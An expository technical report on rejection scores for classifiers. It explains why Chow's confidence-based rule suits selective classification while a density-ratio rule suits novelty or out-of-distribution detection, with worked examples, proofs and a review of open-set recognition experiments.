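# Selective classification and novelty detection: why the best rejection score differs between them

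## Two reasons to reject an input

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might label a photograph "ape" or "bear", or an email "spam" or "not spam". Most classifiers label every input, even when there is little evidence for the label. A classifier with a reject option can instead leave a case unlabelled and pass it to a person or another system. This takes extra work, but in medical diagnosis or engineering a wrong label can be much worse.

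*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two reasons to reject an input, ambiguity and novelty. An ambiguous input lies in a region where the classifier cannot reliably distinguish the known classes, meaning those in its training data. The classes may overlap there, so that identical-looking inputs have different labels, or the model may be too simple to follow the true boundary. More training data fixes neither problem. A novel input is very unlike the training data. It may come from a gap in the training set, a broken sensor, a gradual change in the world since training, or a deliberate attempt to fool the system.

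*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a hypothetical classifier of apes and bears. If the classifier receives a blurred photograph of an ape, and its training photographs included some blurred ones, the input is in-distribution (ID), meaning that it comes from the same distribution as the training data. The correct answer, "ape", is available, though the classifier may or may not give it. If the input is a photograph of a meerkat, both available answers are wrong, however confident the classifier is. The same is true of a photograph of a house number, which differs from the training photographs in both content and style. Researchers call the meerkat a near novel input and the house number a far one.

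### From logits to a rejection

For each known class, a neural network classifier computes a number called a logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the K logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier returns the class with the largest p_k. This largest value, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the network's estimate of the top-class probability m(x), the true probability of the most likely known class given the input x. Even the best possible classifier errs on x with probability 1 − m(x), and a real network's estimate of m(x) can be badly off.

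Suppose the network gives the blurred ape a logit of 0.8 for "ape" and 1.2 for "bear". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, so the classifier wrongly answers "bear" with an MSP of 0.60. The meerkat gets logits of 3.0 for "ape" and 0.8 for "bear", so the classifier answers "ape" with an MSP of 0.90. The house number gets 0.3 and 0.1, so the classifier answers "ape" with an MSP of 0.55. Because the probabilities of "ape" and "bear" must sum to one, softmax can't assign any probability to the input being neither. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to both of the meerkat's logits would leave its MSP at 0.90. Some researchers prefer the maximum logit as a score because it reflects the overall size of the outputs.

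A rejector usually compares a score g(x) with a threshold τ. If g(x) ≥ τ, the system keeps the classifier's label, and otherwise it rejects the input. Raising the threshold generally reduces errors but increases rejections, a trade-off that *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes with an error-reject curve. This trade-off depends only on the order of the scores. Users often also want calibrated scores, so that 80 per cent of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. But as Jaeger and colleagues point out, calibration and ranking are separate properties, and one can choose a threshold on held-out data, for example to reject a fifth of the cases, without calibrating the scores.

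The rejection score does not have to come from the classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues describe rejectors that run as separate filters and pass on only inputs that resemble the training data. Engineers typically use such filters only to detect novelty, because a filter that doesn't use the classifier can't be based on its mistakes. A rejector that uses the classifier's output can catch ambiguous inputs, but how well it does so depends on the quality of the confidence measure.

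The table holds six inputs with invented scores, including the three above.

| Input | Kind | Classifier's answer | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ape | ID | ape (correct) | 0.98 |
| Clear bear | ID | bear (correct) | 0.95 |
| Meerkat | novel, near | ape (wrong) | 0.90 |
| Ape in shadow | ID | ape (correct) | 0.80 |
| Blurred ape | ID | bear (wrong) | 0.60 |
| House number | novel, far | ape (wrong) | 0.55 |

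### Three tasks

In use, a classifier receives a mixture of familiar and novel inputs. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, write the test distribution as

P_te = π · P_in + (1 − π) · P_out

where P_in is the distribution of ID inputs, P_out that of novel inputs, and π the share of ID inputs. Whoever deploys the system usually knows neither π nor P_out. On this footing they state three optimisation problems.

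Selective classification concerns ID inputs alone. The designer chooses a classifier h and a rejector to

minimise P_in(h(x) is wrong and x is accepted), subject to P_in(x is rejected) ≤ b.

The budget b is the largest fraction of inputs that the system may reject. This task is also called misclassification detection or failure prediction. With a budget of one quarter, the system may reject one of the four ID inputs in the table. A threshold of 0.7 on MSP rejects only the blurred ape, which leaves no errors.

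Novelty detection, which most of the literature calls out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, takes no account of whether the classifier is right. The rejector has to

minimise P_out(x is accepted), subject to P_in(x is rejected) ≤ b.

The same budget of one quarter now limits false alarms. At the same threshold of 0.7, the system rejects the house number but accepts the meerkat, so it misses half of the novel inputs. Rejecting the meerkat takes a threshold above 0.90, which would also reject two of the four ID inputs, twice the budget. Rejecting the blurred ape was the entire benefit in selective classification, but here it is a false alarm that uses up the budget, because the image still shows an ape.

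Joint rejection, or selective classification with OOD detection (SCOD), penalises both kinds of failure:

minimise (1 − c_fn) · P_in(h(x) is wrong and x is accepted) + c_fn · P_out(x is accepted), subject to P_te(x is rejected) ≤ b.

The user sets c_fn, between 0 and 1, to weight accepted novel inputs against ordinary mistakes. Accepted novel inputs, such as the meerkat, carry no penalty at c_fn = 0 and are the only errors that count at c_fn = 1. The budget now covers the whole mixture, so rejecting any input uses some of it. With a budget of one half, a perfect rejector would reject exactly the three inputs with wrong answers. MSP rejects the three inputs with the lowest scores, including the ape in shadow, and accepts the meerkat.

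Open-set recognition is a closely related problem. Narasimhan and colleagues describe it as a setting in which some labels are absent from training. For example, the labels might be apes, bears and meerkats, with no meerkat photographs in the training set. The system should label the apes and bears correctly and reject the meerkats. Rejecting the meerkats is therefore novelty detection, for novel inputs that come from the same source of photographs as the known classes. Open-set recognition requires the right label for the blurred ape, whereas joint rejection allows the system to reject it.

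Some inputs don't fit neatly into any of these categories. For example, an ape of a breed missing from the training data comes from a changed distribution, but "ape" is still the right answer. Like most work on OOD detection, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "OOD" only for inputs whose true class is not among the known ones. This report uses "novel" in the same narrow sense.

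Selective classification can also be defined with a fixed penalty for each rejection instead of a budget. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) adopts this formulation, in which a correct label has a loss of 0, a wrong label has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a fixed loss c, usually below one half. The best policy is then to reject when m(x) is too low, which is known as Chow's rule. For novelty detection, the best score is instead the density ratio p_in(x) / p_out(x), which is low where novel inputs are relatively common.

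### Measuring a score

At a given threshold, coverage is the fraction of inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among those inputs. Lowering the threshold step by step traces out the risk-coverage curve. If any answer to a novel input counts as an error, the curve for the six inputs in the table is as follows.

| Accepted inputs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
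| Errors among them | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Risk | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The area under this curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. Averaging the six risks gives 0.247. A perfect ordering, with all three correct answers on top, would give 0.192, and the worst possible ordering would give 0.808. Jaeger and colleagues instead connect the points with straight lines and take the area beneath, which gives 0.206 for the same list. The two methods differ less on thousands of inputs, but published AURC values are comparable only if they use the same method. Jaeger and colleagues also found that an earlier implementation treated inputs with equal scores as separate steps, so the arbitrary order of those inputs added noise to the result.

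AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on how the scores rank the inputs. If a better network labelled the blurred ape correctly and every score stayed the same, AURC would fall from 0.247 to 0.186. Jaeger and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the user cares how many undetected errors remain, not whether good classification or good rejection removed the rest.

AUROC measures only ranking. It is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of another, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For a short list, one can compute it by counting pairs. For novelty detection, pairing the four ID inputs with the two novel inputs gives eight pairs. The ID input has the higher MSP in six of them (the meerkat scores higher than the ape in shadow and the blurred ape), so the AUROC is 0.75. For selective classification, all three correct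 ID answers score higher than the single wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. For joint rejection, the three correct answers score higher than the three wrong ones (one ID, two novel) in eight of nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. The AUROC changes only because the groups being compared change, since the MSP scores are the same in all three cases.

### Doubtful characters and distant ones

The reject option began with machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the recognition of characters blurred by worn type or electrical noise as a problem in statistical decision theory. He considered both minimizing expected cost, given a cost for each kind of decision, and minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate. The second aim is selective classification with a budget. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*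 (1970) gives an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection, which lets one compute the error rate directly from the rejection rates. The trade-off became a standard way of comparing character readers. In one set of tests by the US standards institute NIST, participants submitted more than 115 sets of results, most with a confidence value for each character. NIST plotted the error rate of each system that gave confidence values against its rejection rate. Read from right to left, that plot is a risk-coverage curve.

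Chow's rule does not separately handle inputs that belong to no class. According to Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, Dubuisson and Masson were the first to do so, in 1993. They rejected inputs where the mixture density, the overall density of the known classes, fell below a threshold. They called this distance rejection, in contrast to the ambiguity rejection of Chow and his successors. Their system handles both kinds, which requires two measurements and two thresholds. On Le Capitaine and Frélicot's map of three classes, Chow's rule adds a region in the middle, where the classes meet, and assigns it to all three. Dubuisson and Masson's rule adds a second region around the outside and assigns it to none.

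With deep learning, researchers returned to using one score for both problems. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed MSP as a simple baseline for detecting both errors and novel inputs, and tested it on images, text and speech. They knew that the probabilities could not be taken at face value. A network for handwritten digits gave random noise an average MSP of 91 per cent, and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network's wrong answers averaged 80 per cent. But they claimed that correct answers on familiar inputs tend to score higher still, which is enough for ranking.

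The results supported this, but unevenly. MSP separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on the harder CIFAR-100. It separated CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. Novel inputs were harder to detect when they resembled the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a text classifier on 15 newsgroup subjects and held out 5 others, effectively an open-set test, and MSP detected the held-out subjects with an AUROC of 0.75. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 on words from tweets and 0.61 on words from weblogs, whose style is closer to newspaper prose.

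*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes MSP as a general-purpose baseline that was still hard to beat five years later. But the evidence for using MSP as a single score comes from separate experiments. Some test whether it separates correct from wrong answers, and others test whether it separates familiar from novel inputs. A score can do well in both and still rank the meerkat above the ape in shadow.

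## The best rejection rule for each task

MSP is only a network's estimate, and some of its failures come from poor estimation. To separate those from failures that no amount of training would fix, we can suppose the designer knows the true probability of each known class at every input, and both densities, p_in and p_out. The best rejector for each task can then be calculated. Nobody has this knowledge in practice, and *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) treats the optimal rule as an "ideal procedure" to approximate.

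### Chow's rule

Start with selective classification under a fixed penalty, with a cost of 1 for a wrong answer and c for a rejection. Take a single input x. If the system answers with class k, it is wrong with probability 1 − P(k | x), and this is also the expected cost of the answer. The cheapest answer is therefore the most likely class, at an expected cost of 1 − m(x). Rejecting costs c whatever the input, so the system should

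reject x if 1 − m(x) > c, that is, if m(x) < 1 − c.

The decision at one input doesn't affect the loss at any other, so a rule that minimizes the expected loss at each input also minimizes it overall. Answering and rejecting have the same expected loss when 1 − m(x) = c, where m(x) is the probability of the most likely class and c is the loss from a rejection, with the loss from a mistake set to 1. With c = 0.2, one mistake is as bad as five rejections, and the system answers only when m(x) is at least 0.8.

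With two classes, m(x) is never below one half, so the system never rejects an input if the cost of rejection is one half or more. Charoenphakdee and colleagues assume a lower cost, which makes rejecting better than giving any answer that is less than 50% likely to be right. They also point out that Chow's rule doesn't require the exact probability of the likelier class, only whether it is above 1 − c. At c = 0.2, for example, the system answers whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Their method trains classifiers to find where the probability crosses 1 − c, without estimating it anywhere else. That is enough for one fixed cost, but a designer who wants to change the threshold later needs a score that ranks inputs correctly at every probability level.

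Some mistakes are worse than others, so *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) allows any loss for a wrong label and replaces 1 − m(x) with the conditional risk, the expected loss of the answer given x. The two are the same when all wrong labels have equal loss.

Limiting the number of rejections leads to the same ranking. Suppose a rejector accepts a group of inputs with a 0.3 chance of error and rejects an equally large group with a 0.1 chance of error. Swapping the groups keeps the number of rejections the same and prevents, on average, one error for every five inputs in each group. No such swap can reduce errors once every rejected input has at least as high a chance of error as every accepted one. The best rejector therefore sets a threshold on m(x) that uses all the allowed rejections.

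When several inputs tie at the threshold, the system may have to reject only some of them to stay within its budget. Suppose the budget is 8 per cent, 5 per cent of inputs score below 0.7 and another 10 per cent score exactly 0.7. The system should then reject the 5 per cent and a random three tenths of the tied inputs. Franc and colleagues show that such randomisation can matter when the inputs take finitely many values. With continuous inputs, ties at the threshold almost never occur.

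All this assumes a classifier that always picks the most likely class. For any other classifier h, the best score is q(x), the probability that h's answer is right. It equals m(x) wherever h picks the most likely class and is lower elsewhere. Engineers usually settle on the classifier before they design the rejector, so in practice a confidence score should track q(x).

### The density-ratio rule

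Chow's rule assumes that the input belongs to one of the known classes. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, an early paper on the use of neural networks in industry, identifies novel input as an important potential source of error. To detect such input, the system has to compare the hypothesis that x came from P_in with the hypothesis that it came from P_out.

Zhu and colleagues derive the rule for the case where rejecting an ID input and accepting a novel one count equally. With π as the share of ID inputs, rejecting at x adds π · p_in(x) to the error rate, and accepting adds (1 − π) · p_out(x). The smaller of the two is the better choice, so the system should

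reject x if p_in(x) / p_out(x) < (1 − π) / π.

If half of the inputs are novel, the threshold is 1. If only 5 per cent are novel, it falls to 0.053, and the system rejects x only where novel inputs are more than 19 times as dense as ID ones. The value of π sets the threshold but does not affect the order of the inputs.

Because π is usually unknown, the budget version limits false alarms instead. Let R* be the region where p_in(x) / p_out(x) is below a threshold τ, with τ chosen so that R* contains exactly a fraction b of the ID inputs. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma (1933), R* catches at least as many novel inputs as any other rejection region that contains at most a fraction b of the ID inputs.

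The proof compares the parts where the two regions differ:

P_out(only in R*) ≥ P_in(only in R*) / τ ≥ P_in(only in R) / τ ≥ P_out(only in R).

The first step holds because p_out exceeds p_in / τ everywhere inside R*. The middle step holds because R* contains at least as many ID inputs as R, and removing their overlap subtracts the same amount from both. The last step holds because p_out is at most p_in / τ everywhere outside R*. Adding the overlap back to both sides shows that R* contains at least as many OOD inputs as R.

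*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, extends the lemma to rejectors that may decide by a random draw. If the densities are continuous, such rejectors still can't beat a plain threshold on the ratio. For any threshold, the proof constructs a cost for each kind of error that makes the threshold optimal, so the budget version and the cost version have the same family of solutions.

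It follows that the ratio also has the best AUROC for novelty detection. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of novel inputs caught against the share of ID inputs rejected, with one point for each threshold. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the ratio catches the largest share of novel inputs for any given share of ID inputs rejected, so its curve is never below another score's, whether the novelty is a new class or a different domain. Any strictly increasing function of the ratio, such as its logarithm, ranks the inputs identically and has the same AUROC.

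### One lemma, two pairs of groups

The lemma applies to any two groups of inputs. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) apply it to the inputs that the classifier gets right and those that it gets wrong. If p_c(x) and p_w(x) are the densities of these two groups among ID inputs, then by the lemma the best score for telling them apart is p_c(x) / p_w(x).

Bayes' rule turns this ratio into something familiar. If a is the classifier's overall accuracy, then

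p_c(x) = q(x) · p_in(x) / a and p_w(x) = (1 − q(x)) · p_in(x) / (1 − a).

Dividing one by the other gives

p_c(x) / p_w(x) = [q(x) / (1 − q(x))] · [(1 − a) / a].

The last factor is the same for every input. For the best possible classifier, q(x) equals m(x), so the ratio is m / (1 − m) times a constant. Since m / (1 − m) rises with m, from 4 at m = 0.8 to 9 at m = 0.9, a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to a threshold on m(x). The Neyman-Pearson lemma therefore gives Chow's rule.

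The density p_in(x) cancelled in the division, so the chance that an answer is right, given that the input is ID, doesn't depend on how common such inputs are. A very rare input and a very common one get the same score if the classifier is equally likely to be right about both. The ratio p_in(x) / p_out(x) keeps the density, so it compares how common the input is among ID inputs with how common it is among OOD inputs.

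*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) proves a more general result that contains both rules. The task is to choose which inputs to accept, maximizing the expected total of r(x) while keeping the expected total of l(x) under a limit. The best policy accepts the inputs with the smallest l(x) / r(x). Both rules follow when the expectation is over ID inputs and r(x) = 1, so that the aim is to accept as many ID inputs as possible. If l(x) = 1 − m(x), the limit applies to accepted errors, and the policy is Chow's rule. If l(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x), its expected total over the accepted ID inputs is P_out(x is accepted), and the policy is the density-ratio rule. Joint rejection limits both kinds of failure, and its best score combines the two rules' scores.

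Heng and Soh prove that MSP is optimal for selective classification if it equals the chance of a correct answer at every input. Calibration in the usual sense is a weaker condition, because it only requires the score to match the average accuracy of the inputs that receive it. For example, a score of 0.8 is calibrated if half of those inputs have a 0.95 chance of being classified correctly and the other half have a 0.65 chance, but a better score would rank the first half above the second.

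Heng and Soh also examine the gap between the two largest logits. With two classes, the gap equals the logarithm of the network's estimate of m / (1 − m), so it ranks inputs as MSP does. With more classes, the two can disagree. Suppose a network gives one input a probability of 0.5 for the top class and 0.1 for each of five others, and gives a second input 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes. The gap ranks the first input higher because its top class is five times as likely as the runner-up. MSP ranks the second higher, which is correct if the probabilities are accurate. Their proof for the gap therefore assumes that the classes below the top two have very little probability. In their experiments, where the probabilities were not accurate, the gap still generally did better than MSP.

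### Two classes on a line

A small example, made up for illustration, shows how far apart the two rules can be. Each input is a single number x. The two known classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with variance 1, one centred at −2 and the other at 2. The best classifier answers according to the sign of x and is wrong for 2.3 per cent of ID inputs. The top-class probability is

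m(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4|x|)),

which is 0.5 at x = 0 and rises towards 1 in both directions.

With c = 0.2, Chow's rule rejects x when m(x) < 0.8, that is, when |x| is below about 0.35. This region contains 4.0 per cent of ID inputs, and the classifier would have misclassified about a third of them. The error rate on the remaining inputs is 1.0 per cent. Rejection lowers the expected cost per input from 0.023 to 0.017.

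Now suppose novel inputs are spread uniformly over the interval from −10 to 10, so that p_out is 0.05. The density ratio is about 1.08 at x = 0, 3.99 at x = 2 and 0.04 at x = 5. With a threshold of 1, the density-ratio rule accepts inputs with |x| up to about 3.66 and rejects the rest. It therefore accepts x = 0, where the two known classes are equally likely, and rejects x = 5, where the chance of confusing them is about two in a billion. Chow's rule rejects x = 0 and accepts x = 5.

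The density-ratio rule rejects 4.8 per cent of ID inputs, similar to the 4.0 per cent that Chow's rule rejects, but it catches 63 per cent of novel inputs, compared with 3.5 per cent for Chow's rule. It does not lower the error rate among accepted ID inputs, which rises slightly from 2.3 to 2.4 per cent, because the classifier gets almost all of the rejected ID inputs right.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate a similar case with two normally distributed classes of equal variance. Novel inputs lie far from the class centres, both between the two classes and beyond them. MSP is low between the classes, which they suggest is why it is a strong baseline for both tasks. It is high beyond them, so it misses the novel inputs there.

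Moving the novel inputs changes the result. Suppose that they form a class of their own, with variance 1 and centred at 0, halfway between the known classes. The density ratio becomes

p_in(x) / p_out(x) = e^(−2) · cosh(2x),

where cosh(2x) is the average of e^(2x) and e^(−2x). The ratio is lowest at x = 0 and rises with |x|, just like m(x). One can even write it in terms of m alone, as 0.068 / √(m(1 − m)). The two scores rank all inputs identically.

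If the novel class is centred at 6 instead, the ratio falls steadily as x increases, so the best rule is to reject large values of x. But m(x) is closest to 1 at these values. The table gives the two scores at four inputs.

| x | m(x) | Ratio, novel uniform on [−10, 10] | Ratio, novel centred at 0 | Ratio, novel centred at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.14 | 8.9 million |
| 1 | 0.982 | 2.46 | 0.51 | 83,000 |
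| 2 | 0.9997 | 3.99 | 3.70 | 1,490 |
| 5 | almost 1 | 0.04 | 1,490 | 0.009 |

The AUROC for separating ID from novel inputs summarises each case.

| Novel inputs | AUROC of m(x) | AUROC of the density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−10, 10] | 0.202 | 0.845 |
| Centred at 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Centred at 6 | 0.002 | 0.999 |

In the last row, m(x) ranks inputs almost exactly backwards, giving nearly every novel input a higher score than nearly every ID input. Better estimation wouldn't help, because the example already uses the true m(x). The classifier, the known classes and the ID inputs are the same in all three rows.

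### When the two rankings coincide

The rankings are identical exactly when the density ratio is a strictly increasing function of m(x). Put in terms of the novel inputs, their density must have the form

p_out(x) = p_in(x) · d(m(x)),

where d is a strictly decreasing function. This asks for two things. Inputs with the same top-class probability must have the same density ratio, and novel inputs must become relatively rarer as the top-class probability rises.

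The novel class at 6 fails the first requirement because the inputs 6 and −6 have the same m(x) but different density ratios, about 0.0002 at 6 and more than 10^27 at −6. The uniform novel inputs meet the first requirement because that example is symmetric, but they fail the second because the ratio rises until |x| is about 2 and then falls. The novel class centred at 0 meets both requirements.

The condition always holds when novel inputs have the same distribution as the ID inputs that the best classifier gets wrong. In that case, p_out equals p_w, and the density ratio is (1 − a) / (1 − m(x)). So confidence works as a novelty score to the extent that novel inputs resemble the ID inputs the classifier gets wrong.

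Even when both tasks rank inputs in the same order, so that one score can serve both, they can need different thresholds. With the novel class at 0 and half of all inputs novel, the density-ratio rule rejects inputs with |x| below about 1.34, or m(x) below 0.995. It rejects 82 per cent of the novel inputs but also 26 per cent of the ID ones. Chow's threshold of 0.8, which was based on the penalty for an ordinary mistake, rejects 27 per cent of the novel inputs.

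Narasimhan and colleagues show that confidence can fail as a rejection score in open-set recognition, even though the unseen classes come from the same source as the known ones. A classifier that has learned only apes and bears divides all the probability between those two. If a photograph's true probabilities are 68 per cent for a meerkat, 30 for an ape and 2 for a bear, leaving out the meerkat and rescaling gives "ape" a probability of 0.94. A blurred photograph with true probabilities of 55 per cent for an ape, 40 for a bear and 5 for a meerkat gets only 0.58 for "ape". The likely meerkat gets the higher confidence because rescaling divides by the probability that the input is not novel, which shrinks as novelty becomes more likely.

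Narasimhan and colleagues show that the best open-set rejector can be written as rejecting when the rescaled top probability is above a limit that varies from input to input, whereas MSP rejects when the top probability is below a fixed limit. They also construct a case in which confidence carries no information. If the known classes are all equally likely at every input, m(x) is the same everywhere, however probable the unseen class is, so any threshold on m(x) either accepts all inputs or rejects all of them.

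### The ratio needs a p_out

Chow's rule depends only on the known classes, so in principle the training data are enough to estimate it. The density ratio is undefined without a distribution for novel inputs, and in most applications nobody has a representative sample of those inputs.

The standard workaround is to estimate p_in alone and reject inputs where it is low. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) points out that this makes an assumption about p_out. Thresholding p_in is the same as thresholding the ratio only if p_out is constant, so the method implicitly assumes that novel inputs are uniform over the region that ID inputs occupy. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that under this assumption, thresholding p_in also achieves the best possible AUROC.

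If the assumption is wrong, there is no limit to how much performance can drop. In the example of two classes on a line, the novel inputs might come from a faulty sensor whose readings stay close to 2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ID density is highest there, so ranking by p_in gives an AUROC of about 0.06. The top-class probability does no better than chance. The density ratio reaches about 0.97 because readings so close to 2 are far more common from the faulty sensor than from the known classes.

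Whether novel inputs are uniformly distributed also depends on how one measures the input. If an engineer records the logarithm of brightness instead of brightness, both densities change by the same factor at each input. Their ratio stays the same, but p_in alone may rank the inputs differently. This is why *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* makes its claim only for representations in which the novel inputs are uniform.

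A careless choice of p_out can also give odd results. If novel inputs are assumed to be uniform between −10 and 10, p_out is zero at x = 12, so the rule, taken literally, accepts that input as ID, although the known classes almost never produce such a value. Where p_in is zero and p_out is not, Franc and colleagues set the ratio so that the system always rejects.

Blanchard and colleagues propose learning about p_out from unlabelled inputs collected in use. These follow the mixture P_te, which contains an unknown share of novel inputs. In the notation used above,

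p_te(x) / p_in(x) = π + (1 − π) · p_out(x) / p_in(x).

As long as π is below 1, the left side rises exactly when p_out / p_in does. The detector that best separates the training inputs from the unlabelled ones therefore also best separates ID from novel inputs, and nobody has to label a novel input or know π. This works even where ID inputs are dense. A single reading of 2 from the faulty sensor looks ordinary, but a few hundred of them make the unlabelled data more concentrated around 2 than it would be if every input came from the known classes.

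The method needs enough novel inputs. Blanchard and colleagues bound the extra fraction of novel inputs that a detector misses because it learned from a finite sample. This bound doubles when the share of novel inputs in the mixture halves. The method also adapts only to the kinds of novelty in the sample. If a new fault appears next month and produces readings near −2, the detector will have learned nothing about it.

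## The case for a strong classifier and one confidence score

Estimating the density ratio requires a sample of novel inputs, which most designers don't have. Some researchers argue that designers can do without one by training the ordinary classifier as well as possible and rejecting the inputs on which its confidence is low. In their view, methods built for novelty add little once that is done. The experiments in *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) set the terms of this debate.

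### A weak baseline

Deep learning for open-set recognition began in 2016 with OpenMax. For each known class, OpenMax averages the network's internal features over its training images and fits a probability distribution to the largest distances from that average. If an input's features are unusually far from these averages, OpenMax moves some of the input's score from the known classes to an extra "unknown" class.

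The gains were small. In published results that Vaze and colleagues collected, OpenMax has an AUROC of 0.695 on CIFAR-10, against 0.677 for MSP. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, it has 0.576 against 0.577. *COSTARR* (2025), a paper proposing a newer open-set method, concludes that neither OpenMax nor the related Extreme Value Machine did much better than a good closed-set classifier. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) reports that many researchers gradually dropped such scores because they took too much computation, while thresholds on plain softmax scores remained widely used.

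By 2021, researchers were reporting much larger gains with other methods. One of the strongest, ARPL+CS, had an AUROC of 0.782 on TinyImageNet, 20 points above MSP. But Vaze and colleagues found that the MSP figure came from a network trained for only 30 epochs, or passes through the training images. When they trained the same kind of network for 100 epochs, with the settings that the ARPL researchers used for their own method, MSP reached 0.689. More than half of the 20-point gap had come from the MSP network's weaker training.

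### Accuracy and open-set detection

They then asked whether classifiers that do better on the known classes are better or worse at detecting unseen ones. The better classifiers could plausibly be worse at it, because a network that fits its own classes very closely might represent everything else badly.

To test this, they split the classes of standard image collections into known and unseen ones. On CIFAR-10 and two collections of digits, MNIST and SVHN, they trained on six classes and held out the other four. In the CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 tests, the network learned four classes from CIFAR-10 and then received images from 10 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100. On TinyImageNet, they trained on 20 classes and held out 180. They averaged the results of each test over five different splits of the classes.

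The experiment compared three methods on the same small network. The first was an ordinary classifier scored by maximum softmax probability (MSP). The second, ARPL, learns a "reciprocal point" for each known class, which represents whatever is unlike that class, and scores an input by its largest distance from any of these points. The third, ARPL+CS, adds artificial "confusing samples" during training as stand-ins for unseen classes.

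Across these methods and datasets, closed-set accuracy and open-set AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. Differences between the datasets probably explain part of this. Digits are easy to classify and to separate from other digits, whereas TinyImageNet is hard in both respects, so the correlation could be high even if improving the classifier did not improve detection.

A larger experiment avoids this problem because it keeps the data fixed and varies the network. Vaze and colleagues took networks from several families, trained to recognise the 1000 standard ImageNet classes, and tested them on two sets of 1000 other ImageNet classes. The unseen classes in the hard set are closer in meaning to the known ones than those in the easy set. The correlation between accuracy on the known classes and detection of the unseen ones was 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy set. Among the ResNets alone,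 it was 0.99 on the hard set and 1.00 on the easy set. A vision transformer departed from the trend, but its pre-training data had included some of the supposedly unseen classes.

The same pattern appeared when the novel images came from another dataset. Across four ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images, though this is a small sample. The trend was less clear where accuracy was already very high. One proposed explanation is that more accurate networks are also better calibrated, but the correlations alone don't establish a cause.

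### Improving the classifier

If accuracy and detection rise together, a designer can improve detection with standard methods for training image classifiers. Vaze and colleagues trained for longer, lowered the learning rate more smoothly, and applied stronger random distortions to the training images (augmentation). They also used label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the right class below 1 and divides the rest among the other classes. The table shows the effect on TinyImageNet, with the maximum logit as the score.

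| Training | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, random crops | 64.3% | 0.696 |
| 200 epochs, smoother schedule | 77.7% | 0.748 |
| The same with stronger augmentation | 79.8% | 0.766 |
| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 0.782 |
| The same with a gradual start | 82.5% | 0.784 |
| The same with label smoothing | 84.2% | 0.830 |
| Ensemble of five such networks | 85.3% | 0.840 |

Every step that raised accuracy also raised AUROC, but the gains weren't proportional. Going from 100 to 200 epochs added 13 points of accuracy and 5 points of AUROC. Label smoothing added less than 2 points of accuracy but nearly 5 points of AUROC. On the other datasets, the best setting was no label smoothing. Accuracy is therefore a good but imperfect predictor of open-set detection performance.

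They chose all these settings on a held-out fifth of the known-class training images, so no novel images influenced the choice. They then retrained the competing methods with the same settings. The table gives AUROC on three of their six tests.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, as first published | 0.677 | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| ARPL+CS, as published | 0.910 | 0.951 | 0.782 |
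| MSP, new recipe | 0.901 | 0.940 | 0.827 |
| Maximum logit, new recipe | 0.936 | 0.965 | 0.830 |
| ARPL+CS, new recipe | 0.939 | 0.967 | 0.825 |

The average scores of the maximum logit and the retrained ARPL+CS over all six tests differ by 0.0003. The plain classifier gained 0.156 over its published baseline, with about 0.139 coming from better training and the rest from replacing MSP with the maximum logit.

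The comparison is incomplete for OpenHybrid, which fits a density model to the classifier's features and so comes closer to estimating p_in. Its published AUROC of 0.950 on CIFAR-10 is higher than any result from the new recipe, but Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce its published scores with training shorter than the original 10,000 epochs.

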